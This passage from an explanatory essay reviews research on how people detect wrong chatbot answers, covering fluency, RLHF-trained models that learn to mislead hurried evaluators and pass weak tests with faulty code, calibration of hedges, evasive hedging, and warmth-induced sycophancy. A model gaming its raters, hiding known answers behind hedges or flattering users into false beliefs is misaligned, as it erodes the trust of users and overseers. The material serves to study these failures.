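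GPT-4 was an exception, as judges were slightly less accurate in its debates than in its consultancies. They rated its engagement with its opponent's arguments at 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for human debaters. It also seldom offered new quotations, and an opponent that doesn't point out what is missing gives the judge little help.

A competent opponent can also help by leaving a claim unchallenged. Human debaters quoted less of the story per round than human consultants did, yet judges were more accurate in debates. Michael and colleagues think this is because a claim becomes more credible when an informed rival had the chance to refute it but didn't. Someone talking to a single chatbot can't make that inference, because there may be nobody in the conversation who could have refuted a false claim.

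## Wrong answers that look right: fluency and training for approval

In the consultancy and debate experiments, models argued for wrong answers because researchers told them to. A chatbot can also be wrong without being told to, through an honest error or a fabricated answer like the one about the kettle's 108-degree sensor. Neither contains any insincerity to detect, but a reader might still notice from the content that the answer is false, even when it is as well written as a correct one.

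### Ease of reading as a sign of truth

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in information. People tend to treat this ease as a sign of truth, usually without realizing it. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were slightly more likely to judge a statement true when the color made it easy to read. Repetition also makes a statement easier to take in, and people are more likely to believe a statement they have seen before, even if they had no evidence for it the first time. Psychologists call this the truth effect.

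Trusting clear writing may serve people fairly well when the writer is human. People who understand a subject can often explain it clearly, while people who are bluffing may ramble or misuse terms, so clear writing has some validity as a cue in the lens model's sense. It is a less valid cue when the writer is a language model, because a model can write smoothly about subjects on which it is mistaken. If readers trust a model's clear writing as much as a person's, they rely on it too heavily, much as judges of human liars rely too heavily on how competent a speaker seems.

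Vidotto (2026), in *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth*, attributes people's belief in fluent but false text partly to the truth effect and excessive reliance on automation. Vidotto also argues that such text can give readers the impression that someone is deceiving them, when the cause is training that favors plausible wording over truth. A reader who discovers that a polished answer was false may therefore mistake an unwitting error for a lie.

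A long, eloquent answer can take more effort to read than a curt one. People who rate an eloquent chatbot highly may do so because they find it easy to read, but also because they take good writing as a sign of expertise or simply enjoy it. An experiment that compares two writing styles can show that style matters without showing why.

### Eloquence against accuracy

In the 2026 experiment *Users' perception of chatbot language fluency and hallucination*, communication scientists at Radboud University had participants read conversations about *The Lord of the Rings* in which the chatbot was either fluent or curt, and either made errors or didn't. The participants had all passed a quiz on the subject, so they had a fair chance of spotting the errors. According to the university's research news page *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, users rated a fluent chatbot that gave wrong answers just as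 highly as a curt one that gave correct answers.

The tie shows that good writing can make up for errors in an overall rating, even among people who know the subject, but it doesn't show that the readers missed the errors. Suppose that errors lower a chatbot's rating by one point and eloquence raises it by one point. An eloquent chatbot that makes errors would then tie with a curt, accurate one even if every reader noticed every error. To find out whether errors affected the ratings, one has to compare chatbots that write equally well and differ only in accuracy.

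An overall rating also differs from belief in a particular claim. A reader might find a chatbot credible in general but reject its account of who forged the rings. This reader would mainly be at risk of believing a wrong answer to the next question, if they didn't know the right one and relied on their good opinion of the chatbot.

An older study suggests that programmers react in a similar way. Workplace Insight's *ChatGPT produces half-baked answers most of the time* (2024) reports that Purdue University researchers asked ChatGPT 517 programming questions and found misinformation in 52% of its answers. People still tended to trust it because they found it polite and well-spoken. The error rate is long out of date, but people may still react to ChatGPT's manner in the same way. It is hard to verify that its manner explains their trust, because its answers differed from human ones in content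 and length as well as style.

### Small errors and large ones

People notice some falsehoods when they rate individual answers. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), 419 people rated the accuracy of GPT-3.5 answers on a five-point scale. Some answers were genuine, while others contained a minor or major hallucination. The table shows the average rating and the share of answers that people judged correctly, by accepting a genuine answer or rejecting a false one.

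| Type of answer | Average accuracy rating | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.99 | 72% |
| Minor hallucination | 3.21 | 29% |
| Major hallucination | 2.43 | 53% |

The average rating fell by 0.78 points between genuine answers and minor hallucinations, and by the same amount between minor and major ones. People's likes, dislikes and shares followed the same order. So readers can tell these answers apart, and well enough to be useful when the error is large. But answers with a minor hallucination still scored above the middle of the scale, and people recognized fewer than a third of them as false.

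These percentages give a rough idea of sensitivity. People failed to accept 28% of the genuine answers, so the false alarm rate was at most 28%. That makes d′ at least

z(53%) − z(28%) ≈ 0.08 − (−0.58) = 0.66

for major hallucinations and at least 0.03 for minor ones. The true values are probably higher, because some people will have given a genuine answer a middling rating without calling it false. The gap in average ratings suggests that readers did somewhat better than guessing even on minor errors.

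A d′ of 0.66 is well above the 0.2 or so that people achieve with human liars, but the tasks are different. These readers were judging whether an answer was true, so they could compare it with what they already knew. This makes large errors easier to notice than small ones. Anyone can see that a chatbot is wrong if it claims the kettle runs on diesel, but 108 degrees looks like an ordinary specification.

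Nahar and colleagues also found that warning people the answers might be inaccurate helped them detect hallucinations without significantly changing how truthful they found genuine answers. General wariness would have made both kinds of answer seem less truthful, as it seems to have done among the quiz takers who grew suspicious of Claude. A possible explanation, based on truth-default theory, is that the warning prompted people to check answers against what they knew.

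That would help only where the participants knew something relevant. They had also been asked to rate accuracy, so even those who saw no warning were probably more alert than someone who wants a quick answer. A permanent notice under every answer might have less effect, since people get used to it.

### What training for approval rewards

Training on human feedback can affect how hard a model's errors are to notice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2025 book, illustrates how much of this training's effect is on style. In its example, a large model without the training was given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida and John McCain's later election defeat. A model with the training would name Bush in one tidy sentence and stop.

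Both responses contain the right name, and the tidy one is much more useful, but it would look just as tidy with the wrong name. Rambling can be a sign that the model isn't really answering the question, and training removes that sign from wrong answers as well as right ones.

Raters can also favor wrong answers for reasons other than failing to notice the errors. According to *The Polite Liar* (2025), raters often prefer a confident answer that is slightly wrong to an accurate one that hedges. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes research showing that raters also tend to favor answers that match a user's beliefs.

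Training for approval can make a model's wrong answers more convincing without making them less common. Suppose raters approve 80% of correct answers, 60% of wrong answers with a coherent argument and 20% of wrong answers with a muddled one. A model that gives muddled wrong answers can raise its approval from 20% to 80% by learning to answer correctly. If it can't do that, because the question is too hard or it lacks information, it can still reach 60% by arguing more coherently. Training reinforces whatever raised approval, whether or not the answers became more accurate, so this can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone.

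The same example shows why training for approval doesn't always produce this result. If raters approve correct answers more often than plausible wrong ones, and the model can find the correct answers, it scores highest by being accurate. The gap between approval and accuracy should widen most on questions where the model can't find the truth or the raters can't recognize it.

### An experiment with small models

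*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having people check answers from the same models before and after training for approval. The models were weak even for their time, with only about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

In some tasks, the model answered questions about long stories and articles by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the text but had only three minutes to decide which answer was right. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

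The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways. In one, the reward came from a model of human verdicts on similar arguments, taken from Khan and colleagues' debate research. In the other, it came from a model of ordinary users' preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. On programming problems, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

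A false approval is a wrong output that an evaluator judged correct. Wen and colleagues calculated the false approval rate on items that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in item difficulty can't explain the increase.

| Task and reward | False approvals before | False approvals after | All evaluator errors before | All evaluator errors after | Change in total approvals |
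|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Questions, general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% | +14.3 points |

The models hardly became more accurate. With the first reward, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

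The table also shows that the evaluators hadn't simply become more trusting. Approving a wrong output adds an error, while approving a correct one removes an error. If the share of correct outputs stays the same, then

change in wrong approvals = (change in total approvals + change in errors) / 2

After training with the first reward, evaluators approved about 11 more wrong answers and five fewer correct ones out of every hundred outputs. With the second reward, they approved about eight more wrong answers and one more correct one. For programs, they approved about 14 more wrong ones and no more correct ones. Training had made right and wrong outputs harder to tell apart. If evaluators had simply trusted everything more, they would have approved more correct outputs too.

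The evaluators don't seem to have put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes on questions with both models, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors with the trained model, so the increase wasn't due to a few gullible people.

### How the answers got past the evaluators

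The evaluators' comments help explain what changed. Both versions of the question-answering model made up evidence, but the untrained version's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. The untrained version also contradicted itself, in one case starting in favor of answer A and ending in favor of B. The trained version stuck to one answer, picked out passages that seemed to support it, and made subtler errors about cause and effect.

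In one example, the trained model argued that making research free to read would increase publishers' funds. It supported this with made-up figures for how much the change would add to the British and Australian economies. An evaluator agreed that the statistics showed the answer was correct. Even if the figures were real, a gain to the economy wouldn't show that publishers had more money. A reader could find this gap without looking anything up, but the numbers apparently made it less noticeable.

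Some of the trained model's wrong programs looked right because they passed all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas the untrained model's wrong programs usually failed the first. In one case, an evaluator accepted a program from the trained model that passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's attempt. The trained model's wrong programs were also less readable, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so evaluators couldn't easily follow them and had to rely on their own tests.

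This doesn't fit processing fluency, which would lead people to trust programs that are easier to read. The common factor seems to be how people check answers. Evaluators looked for contradictions in arguments and ran simple tests on programs, and after training, those checks were less likely to catch the models' errors.

Wen and colleagues don't show that the models knew their answers were wrong, so the answers are best described as fabricated. They also tried a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activations. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the models in this study. We would expect this result if the models had nothing to conceal, but the method may also have failed because it doesn't work on a different kind of model.

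### Whether ordinary training has this effect

Later work casts doubt on the cause of these results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the experiment's code cut the texts drastically during training. The question-answering model received only the first few hundred tokens, out of an average of about 5,000. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened texts, and it classified 86% to 88% of the shortened ones as not containing enough information to answer the question.

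The model that supplied the reward was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the text, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. This is close to the worst case in the example above, where the model can't find the truth and the rater can't recognize it.

When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, each of their models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The models had in effect stopped answering the questions and were arguing for a letter they would have chosen whatever the question. This is closer to what Frankfurt called bullshit than to lying, because the arguments don't depend on the truth.

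Chandna and colleagues then fixed the setup with the general reward. They switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, had it reason before answering, and gave the full story to both the model and its rater. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with around 50% throughout the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but shortened the story again and withheld it from the rater, the trained model did little better than guessing, which suggests that most of the gain came from access to the full story.

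Chandna and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in the programming task. The software cut about a third of the problem descriptions short and limited the length of the model's programs. Under a length limit, a model may learn to write dense code, which could explain some of the lost readability. They didn't rerun this part, but would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect there.

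Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply published with another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They point out that truncation is common in popular training software, and that they deliberately withheld the text from the rater because real people can't check a long article for every answer. The second point is reasonable, since developers do have to rely on raters who can't verify everything. But a rater who can't check a long text differs from one who has never seen it, and they don't explain why the model should have to answer questions about a story it couldn't read.

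We can therefore learn little from the original result about how much ordinary training for approval misleads people. But it is still good evidence that hurried evaluators can become worse at spotting errors when a model is trained to please a badly informed rater. Users also ask chatbots about things the model has no information on, so the conditions aren't entirely artificial.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and write that this has already happened in commercial systems that learned from users' reactions. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had caused a related problem, making the model excessively flattering. Newer models can be convincing when they are wrong, as the consultancy experiment with Opus 4.5 showed, but that experiment didn't compare versions with and without training for approval, so it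 can't show what the training contributed.

In the repaired experiment, Chandna and colleagues measured the model's accuracy but didn't repeat the human evaluations, so we also don't know whether its remaining errors became harder to spot. That can happen even as a model becomes more accurate. Suppose a model starts with 48% wrong answers, of which people approve 46.7%, and ends with 28% wrong answers, of which they approve 70.2%. Out of every hundred answers, people would approve about 20 wrong ones after training, compared with 22 before. They would be misled slightly less often, but would catch only three in ten of the remaining errors, compared with more than half before.

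## Hedging and stated confidence

Readers might catch more of a model's errors if it marked doubtful answers with hedges such as "perhaps" or "I'm not sure". A hedge helps only if the confidence it conveys matches the model's internal probability that its answer is right, and if the reader ends up with that same level of confidence.

A language model's wording often doesn't show how confident it is. Suppose a shop's chatbot has no product sheet and puts the chance that a kettle switches itself off at 55%. If it writes "Yes, it switches itself off", the customer may come away 90% sure. The chatbot gave the answer it rated more likely, so it hasn't lied, but it left out its uncertainty.

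### The calibration and discrimination gaps

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025) compares the reader's confidence with the model's in two ways. The calibration gap is how much less closely the reader's confidence matches the model's accuracy than the model's own probability does. The discrimination gap is how much worse the reader is than the model at assigning higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones.

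Suppose a chatbot answers 20 questions in the same assured tone, and a reader gives every answer an 85% chance of being right.

| Model's internal probability | Answers | Right answers | Reader's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 85% |
| 40% | 10 | 4 | 85% |

The model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated because they match how often it is right. The reader expects 17 right answers out of 20 and gets 13, so the reader's error and the calibration gap are both 20 percentage points.

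Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The model's probability is higher for the right answer in 59% of such pairs and tied in 36%, for a score of 77%. The reader's confidence is the same for both answers in every pair, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing. The discrimination gap is therefore 27 points.

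A general warning could correct readers' overall confidence without helping them tell which answers to doubt. If readers heard that this chatbot is right 65% of the time and lowered their confidence in every answer to 65%, the calibration error would vanish, but they would be as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

Steyvers and colleagues measured both gaps with 301 people and three older models: GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and the researchers recorded the probability each model gave to the letter it chose. GPT-4o answered trivia questions, and the researchers asked it whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". Each participant read 40 answers and estimated the chance that each was right. Some saw the models' ordinary explanations, and others saw versions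 with added hedges or expressions of confidence.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (points)** | | | |
| Model's internal probability | 10.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 26.4 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
| Readers, wording matched to the model's confidence | 15.0 | 22.5 | 11.1 |
| **Discrimination (50% is guessing)** | | | |
| Model's internal probability | 75.1% | 74.6% | 78.1% |
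| Readers, ordinary explanations | 58.9% | 60.2% | 59.3% |
| Readers, wording matched to the model's confidence | 69.4% | 65.2% | 68.9% |

The formula for pairs gives a d′ of 0.32 to 0.37 for people who read ordinary explanations, and about 1 for the models' own probabilities. The readers told right answers from wrong ones only a little better than people tell human liars from truth-tellers. Participants who thought they knew a subject well did no better on questions about it.

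The choice of questions partly explains the calibration gap. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, so GPT-4o was right on 63% of the questions in the experiment but 85% of a broader sample. A reader who expected the usual level of accuracy would have been overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't explain the discrimination gap, but the prompts might explain some of it. The researchers gave the model its answer and asked it to explain why, which encourages it to defend the answer without mentioning doubt.

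Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest had nine, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Discrimination was 54% with the long versions and 57% with the shortest, and the evidence favors no real difference. Both versions gave the same answers, so the longer ones were no more accurate.

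### How much matched wording helps

Each participant saw a mixture of "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure", regardless of the model's probability, so no one saw a set of answers whose wording consistently matched the model's confidence. The researchers afterwards kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match, and in those the discrimination gap was between a third and two thirds smaller.

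They also chose the cut-offs between the three wordings to give the best results on the same data, which makes the method look better than it is. For GPT-3.5, discrimination averaged 64.9% and calibration error averaged 20.3 points across all possible cut-offs. Both are still better than with ordinary explanations, but the improvement is clearly smaller than in the table.

Matched wording helped participants judge the model's answers, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate, because people can doubt an answer without knowing the right one. In the multiple-choice tests, participants also gave their own answers, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

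### Hedges placed at random

People can act on a hedge if they can look up the answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot. Half the answers were wrong. For some participants, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". Others saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

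| | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly | Willingness to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |

First-person hedges reduced agreement by about six points and raised accuracy by about nine. They also made people less willing to use the system. The changes with impersonal hedges were not statistically significant.

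The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so the hedges gave no information about which answers to doubt. They seem to have helped by making people check the answers. Participants who saw first-person hedges reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others.

The benefit also extended to answers without a hedge. People in the first-person group were right 73.6% of the time on unhedged answers and 75.7% on hedged ones, compared with 63.9% for people who saw no hedges at all. Seeing a few hedges may have made people warier of the whole system. The figures come from separate statistical models, so the comparison is rough.

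General wariness pays when half the answers are wrong. Within the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when it was right. On these figures, a random hedge helps only if more than about 26% of the AI's answers are wrong:

3.0 / (3.0 + 8.4) ≈ 26%

For impersonal hedges, the threshold is about 43%. These estimates are imprecise, but they show why the result may not carry over to a more accurate assistant, since hedges placed at random would mostly cast doubt on good answers.

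### Hedges on the right and the wrong answers

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how much the placement of hedges matters. They showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle game and asked whether they would accept each of the AI's moves. In the game, a person describes a piece, and an AI partner, GPT-4.1, picks one and reports back. The person can't see which piece GPT-4.1 picked, and its report often just repeats the instruction. Only about 36% of the moves were right.

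Some participants saw the original messages. For others, the researchers added a precise description of the piece, either alone or with a hedge. In one hedged version, they used the answer key to put hedges on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. In the other, they added a hedge wherever the model's stated probabilities were spread over many pieces. A final group saw the original messages and the board. In the d′ column, refusing a move counts as judging it wrong, and the values are calculated from the group averages.

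| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.02 |
| Description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 0.61 |
| Description, hedges only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 0.98 |
| Description, hedges from the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 0.25 |
| Original message and the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 0.90 |

With the original messages, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. A precise description helped a good deal because it gave them something to compare with the instruction, although they thought the AI sounded just as confident as before. Accurate hedges then helped about as much as seeing the board.

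Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty seem to have reduced the benefit of the descriptions. When such a hedge accompanied a correct move, acceptance of that move fell from 87% to 49%. The overall difference from descriptions alone was not statistically significant, so these hedges may have had no overall effect, but they were clearly worse than accurate hedges.

The model's uncertainty was a poor guide to its errors. About 69% of the moves the researchers hedged because of this uncertainty were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves. That gives a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.3, similar to the ratio for people's suspicions of human liars. Participants nevertheless thought the AI sounded as unsure in these hedges as in those based on the answer key, and they could not tell from a message which kind it contained.

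In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) found that showing a model's uncertainty as numbers or colors did not reliably improve people's accuracy. The 192 participants answered hard medical questions with help from a small version of GPT-4o that was wrong half the time. Some saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and some saw uncertain words shaded red.

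The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often. The scores for each step made them less likely to check other sources, perhaps because a detailed breakdown of uncertainty makes it look as if someone has already checked the answer. In Kim's experiment, however, verbal hedges made people more likely to check other sources. Showing uncertainty therefore doesn't by itself make people more careful.

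### How closely models' hedges follow their doubt

The wording of an answer can strongly affect whether people rely on it when they have little else to go on. In a simulated trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". In Liu's quiz, people also agreed more with answers that expressed total confidence. If people respond this strongly to expressions of confidence, those expressions should reflect how likely the answer is to be correct.

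Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether a model uses each hedge consistently to mark the same level of confidence. A model might write "perhaps" when it is 80% sure, which would be odd but still useful if it always did so. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the question again several times and counting how often the new answers contradicted it. They then averaged these estimates over all sentences containing the same hedge, for 13 models and 11 sets of questions.

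GPT-5's confidence in a sentence with a particular hedge was typically 11 points away from its average confidence for that hedge. When Liu and Cohan applied the averages from one set of questions to another, the gap grew to 26 points. So someone who had learned what GPT-5's "I think" means in one subject would often misread it in another.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on this test, with errors of 8 and 12 points, but the confidence behind its hedges varied very little from one phrase to another, so they were consistent but not very informative. For most models, the ranking of phrases was also much less stable across subjects once Liu and Cohan left out sentences with no hedge. A reader may therefore learn more from whether a model hedges at all than from which hedge it uses.

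Stated confidence is an even weaker signal because habits of speech differ between languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted GPT-4o to include an expression of certainty or doubt in its answers to exam questions. Weak expressions such as "I think" made up 59% of these expressions in Japanese but only a small share in English, which matches how people use the two languages. Bilingual participants were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English equivalent, which makes sense if Japanese hedges are often just politeness.

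Strong expressions of certainty weren't very reliable either. Averaged over five languages, 15% of the answers GPT-4o gave with near-absolute certainty were wrong, and it was only slightly more accurate when it sounded certain than when it didn't. Two Llama models were no more accurate when they sounded certain.

Training may improve the match between a model's words and its internal confidence. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for stating its confidence faithfully. But even faithful hedging doesn't reveal errors made with high confidence. When Poelitz and colleagues filled the puzzle board with pieces resembling the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50% while the models' uncertainty barely changed. The models usually settled on one lookalike, with almost as much confidence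 as they would have had in the right piece.

### Two meanings of a hedge

A hedge can be an honest report of doubt or a way to avoid a question. Suppose a customer asks whether a kettle switches itself off, and a shop's chatbot answers, "I'm not certain about this model, but many kettles do." If the chatbot has no product sheet, the reply is honest. If it has a sheet saying the kettle doesn't switch itself off, the same reply hides the answer. The claim about other kettles is still true, but "I'm not certain" is a lie because the chatbot has been given the answer.

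People tend to assume that a system's expressed doubt is real. Kim and colleagues asked the 186 participants who had seen hedges why the system expressed uncertainty, and 102 thought it had been unable to answer the question, for example because its sources conflicted. A few suspected that it wanted to avoid responsibility for mistakes, or that its developers had restricted medical advice. All of these explanations were wrong because the researchers had inserted the hedges at random, which participants could not have known from the text.

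A model's hedging is useful to a reader if the model hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong. Suppose two chatbots are each wrong 20% of the time, and each hedges on 20% of its answers. One is careful and hedges on 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, a likelihood ratio of 6. The other is evasive and hedges on 20% of both, a ratio of 1.

| | Careful chatbot | Evasive chatbot |
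|---|---|---|
| Chance that a hedged answer is wrong | 60% | 20% |
| Chance that an unhedged answer is wrong | 10% | 20% |

If two models hedge equally often, a reader can't tell them apart by counting hedges. A hedged answer from one can also look exactly like a hedged answer from the other, so the reader would need to know which answers were wrong.

Real models can fall anywhere in this range, and the same model's position can change with the input format. Poelitz and colleagues replayed the puzzle game with GPT-5 and recorded when it asked for clarification before choosing a piece. With pictures of the board, GPT-5 asked on 22.3% of the turns where the original AI partner had been wrong and 11.1% of the turns where the partner had been right, a likelihood ratio of 2. With written descriptions of the same boards, the figures were 29.4% and 26.5%, a ratio of 1.1.

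People can learn how a model's stated confidence relates to its accuracy if they get enough feedback. In Li and Steyvers (2026), *Learning to Trust*, 200 people saw an AI's numerical confidence in 50 answers, judged each answer right or wrong, and immediately found out whether their judgment was correct. When the AI was consistently overconfident, the accuracy of people's judgments rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. When high confidence instead meant that the AI was probably wrong, 44% of people failed to learn the pattern.

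The task was far easier than judging a real model, because the confidence numbers separated right and wrong answers so well that an ideal judge would have scored 97%. In Steyvers's earlier study, the models' internal probabilities had a d′ of about 1, which would limit even an ideal judge to about 69% if half the answers were wrong. People who use chatbots also seldom find out right away whether an answer was right.

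Readers can reasonably take a hedge as honest doubt when tests on similar questions show that the model's hedged answers are wrong more often than its unhedged ones. Users can run a small test themselves with questions they can check, although Liu and Cohan's results suggest that a model's record in one subject may not carry over to another. A specific hedge deserves more attention than a vague one. A customer who reads "The sheet doesn't mention a cut-off" knows what is missing and where to look, and can confirm it with the shop.

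It is reasonable to read a hedge as evasive when the model can answer the question. Researchers can check this by asking the same question neutrally, as Ren and colleagues did to detect lies, and seeing whether the model stops hedging. A user can sometimes do the same in a new conversation. Hedges are also suspicious if they cluster on questions whose answers would embarrass the company that runs the chatbot, while the chatbot answers equally difficult questions plainly. The guilty chatbot's extra hedges in RogueAI were probably evasive in this way.

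A record of honest hedging protects readers less when a model has a reason to deceive them. Such a model could hedge accurately on most questions and then give a false answer with complete confidence on the one that matters, and a better record would make that answer more convincing.

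## Friendliness and apology

People also judge good faith by signs that have little to do with the content of a statement, such as a friendly tone or an apology after a mistake. In Hartwig and Bond's figures, honest human speakers come across as slightly friendlier than liars, but judges give friendliness about twice the weight it deserves. Developers train a language model to be friendly or ask for friendliness in a prompt, and the model can then use the same cheerful tone whether its answer is right or wrong.

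### Belief in a friendly chatbot

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person chose a question from a list, and the assistant replied with false information in either a highly conversational style or a plainer one. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). People found the false information more credible when the assistant was conversational. Liao and Sundar think this style makes people less likely to see the assistant as a mere machine that can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions.

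The researchers also showed some participants a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had to press a verification button before continuing, or could choose to press one, and the rest had no such option. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button, and nearly half of those given the choice did so. The icon alone didn't lower trust. A warning did help people spot fabricated answers in Nahar and colleagues' experiment, but those participants were already rating accuracy.

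People who chose to press the button may have been more sceptical to begin with. The button also let them see whether evidence backed the assistant's reply, so their loss of trust doesn't show that they had noticed anything wrong with the text.

Every health claim in the experiment was false, so the results can't show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling true claims from false ones or just more trusting. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. The chatbot's answers were correct half the time. Some participants saw neutral answers, and others saw the same answers reworded in a warm style, with emojis, emotional language and the opening "Amazing question!" Everyone could search the web.

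The warm style raised the odds that people would agree with the chatbot by a factor of 2.1 when it was wrong (p = 0.03) and 1.9 when it was right, though the second result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth makes people rely too much on chatbots, but it seems to have made people readier to accept any answer. That would change their threshold for suspicion but not their sensitivity. Warmth had no significant effect on how many questions people got right.

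A browser extension recorded which pages people opened. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none, so checking was mostly a personal habit. People were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, so nothing in the text seems to have prompted them to check the wrong answers in particular. However, the researchers had edited the right and wrong answers to have a similar structure, which may have removed some cues.

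### Whether friendlier models make more mistakes

In these experiments, researchers chose the tone and the accuracy of the answers separately, but in a real model the two can be linked. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, including GPT-4o, on real conversations after rewriting the chatbot's replies in a warmer style. They then tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

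The warm versions gave more wrong answers than the originals, and the size of the gap depended on what else the user wrote. The figures come from separate statistical models, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm versions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
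| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Training itself doesn't seem to be the cause. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations with cold, direct replies, the models' error rates changed by anywhere from a three-point rise to a 13-point fall. All but the smallest of the warm models also did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so they hadn't simply lost their knowledge.

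Some of these errors may therefore be lies. For example, a warm model might say the Earth is round when asked plainly, but agree with a sad user who thinks it is flat. Ibrahim and colleagues compare error rates but don't check whether a model that gives a wrong answer also gives the right one elsewhere, so they don't show how often this happens.

The results also suggest that readers may draw the wrong conclusion from a friendly tone. Suppose the original model is wrong 20% of the time and the warm version 27.4%, and a reader sees equal numbers of answers from each. A warm style would then be about 1.2 times as common among wrong answers as among right ones. Warmth would be a weak sign of error, no better than people's suspicions are as a sign that a human is lying, but people treat it as a reason to believe. If a reader uses only the warm model and its tone never changes, the tone can't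 help them tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

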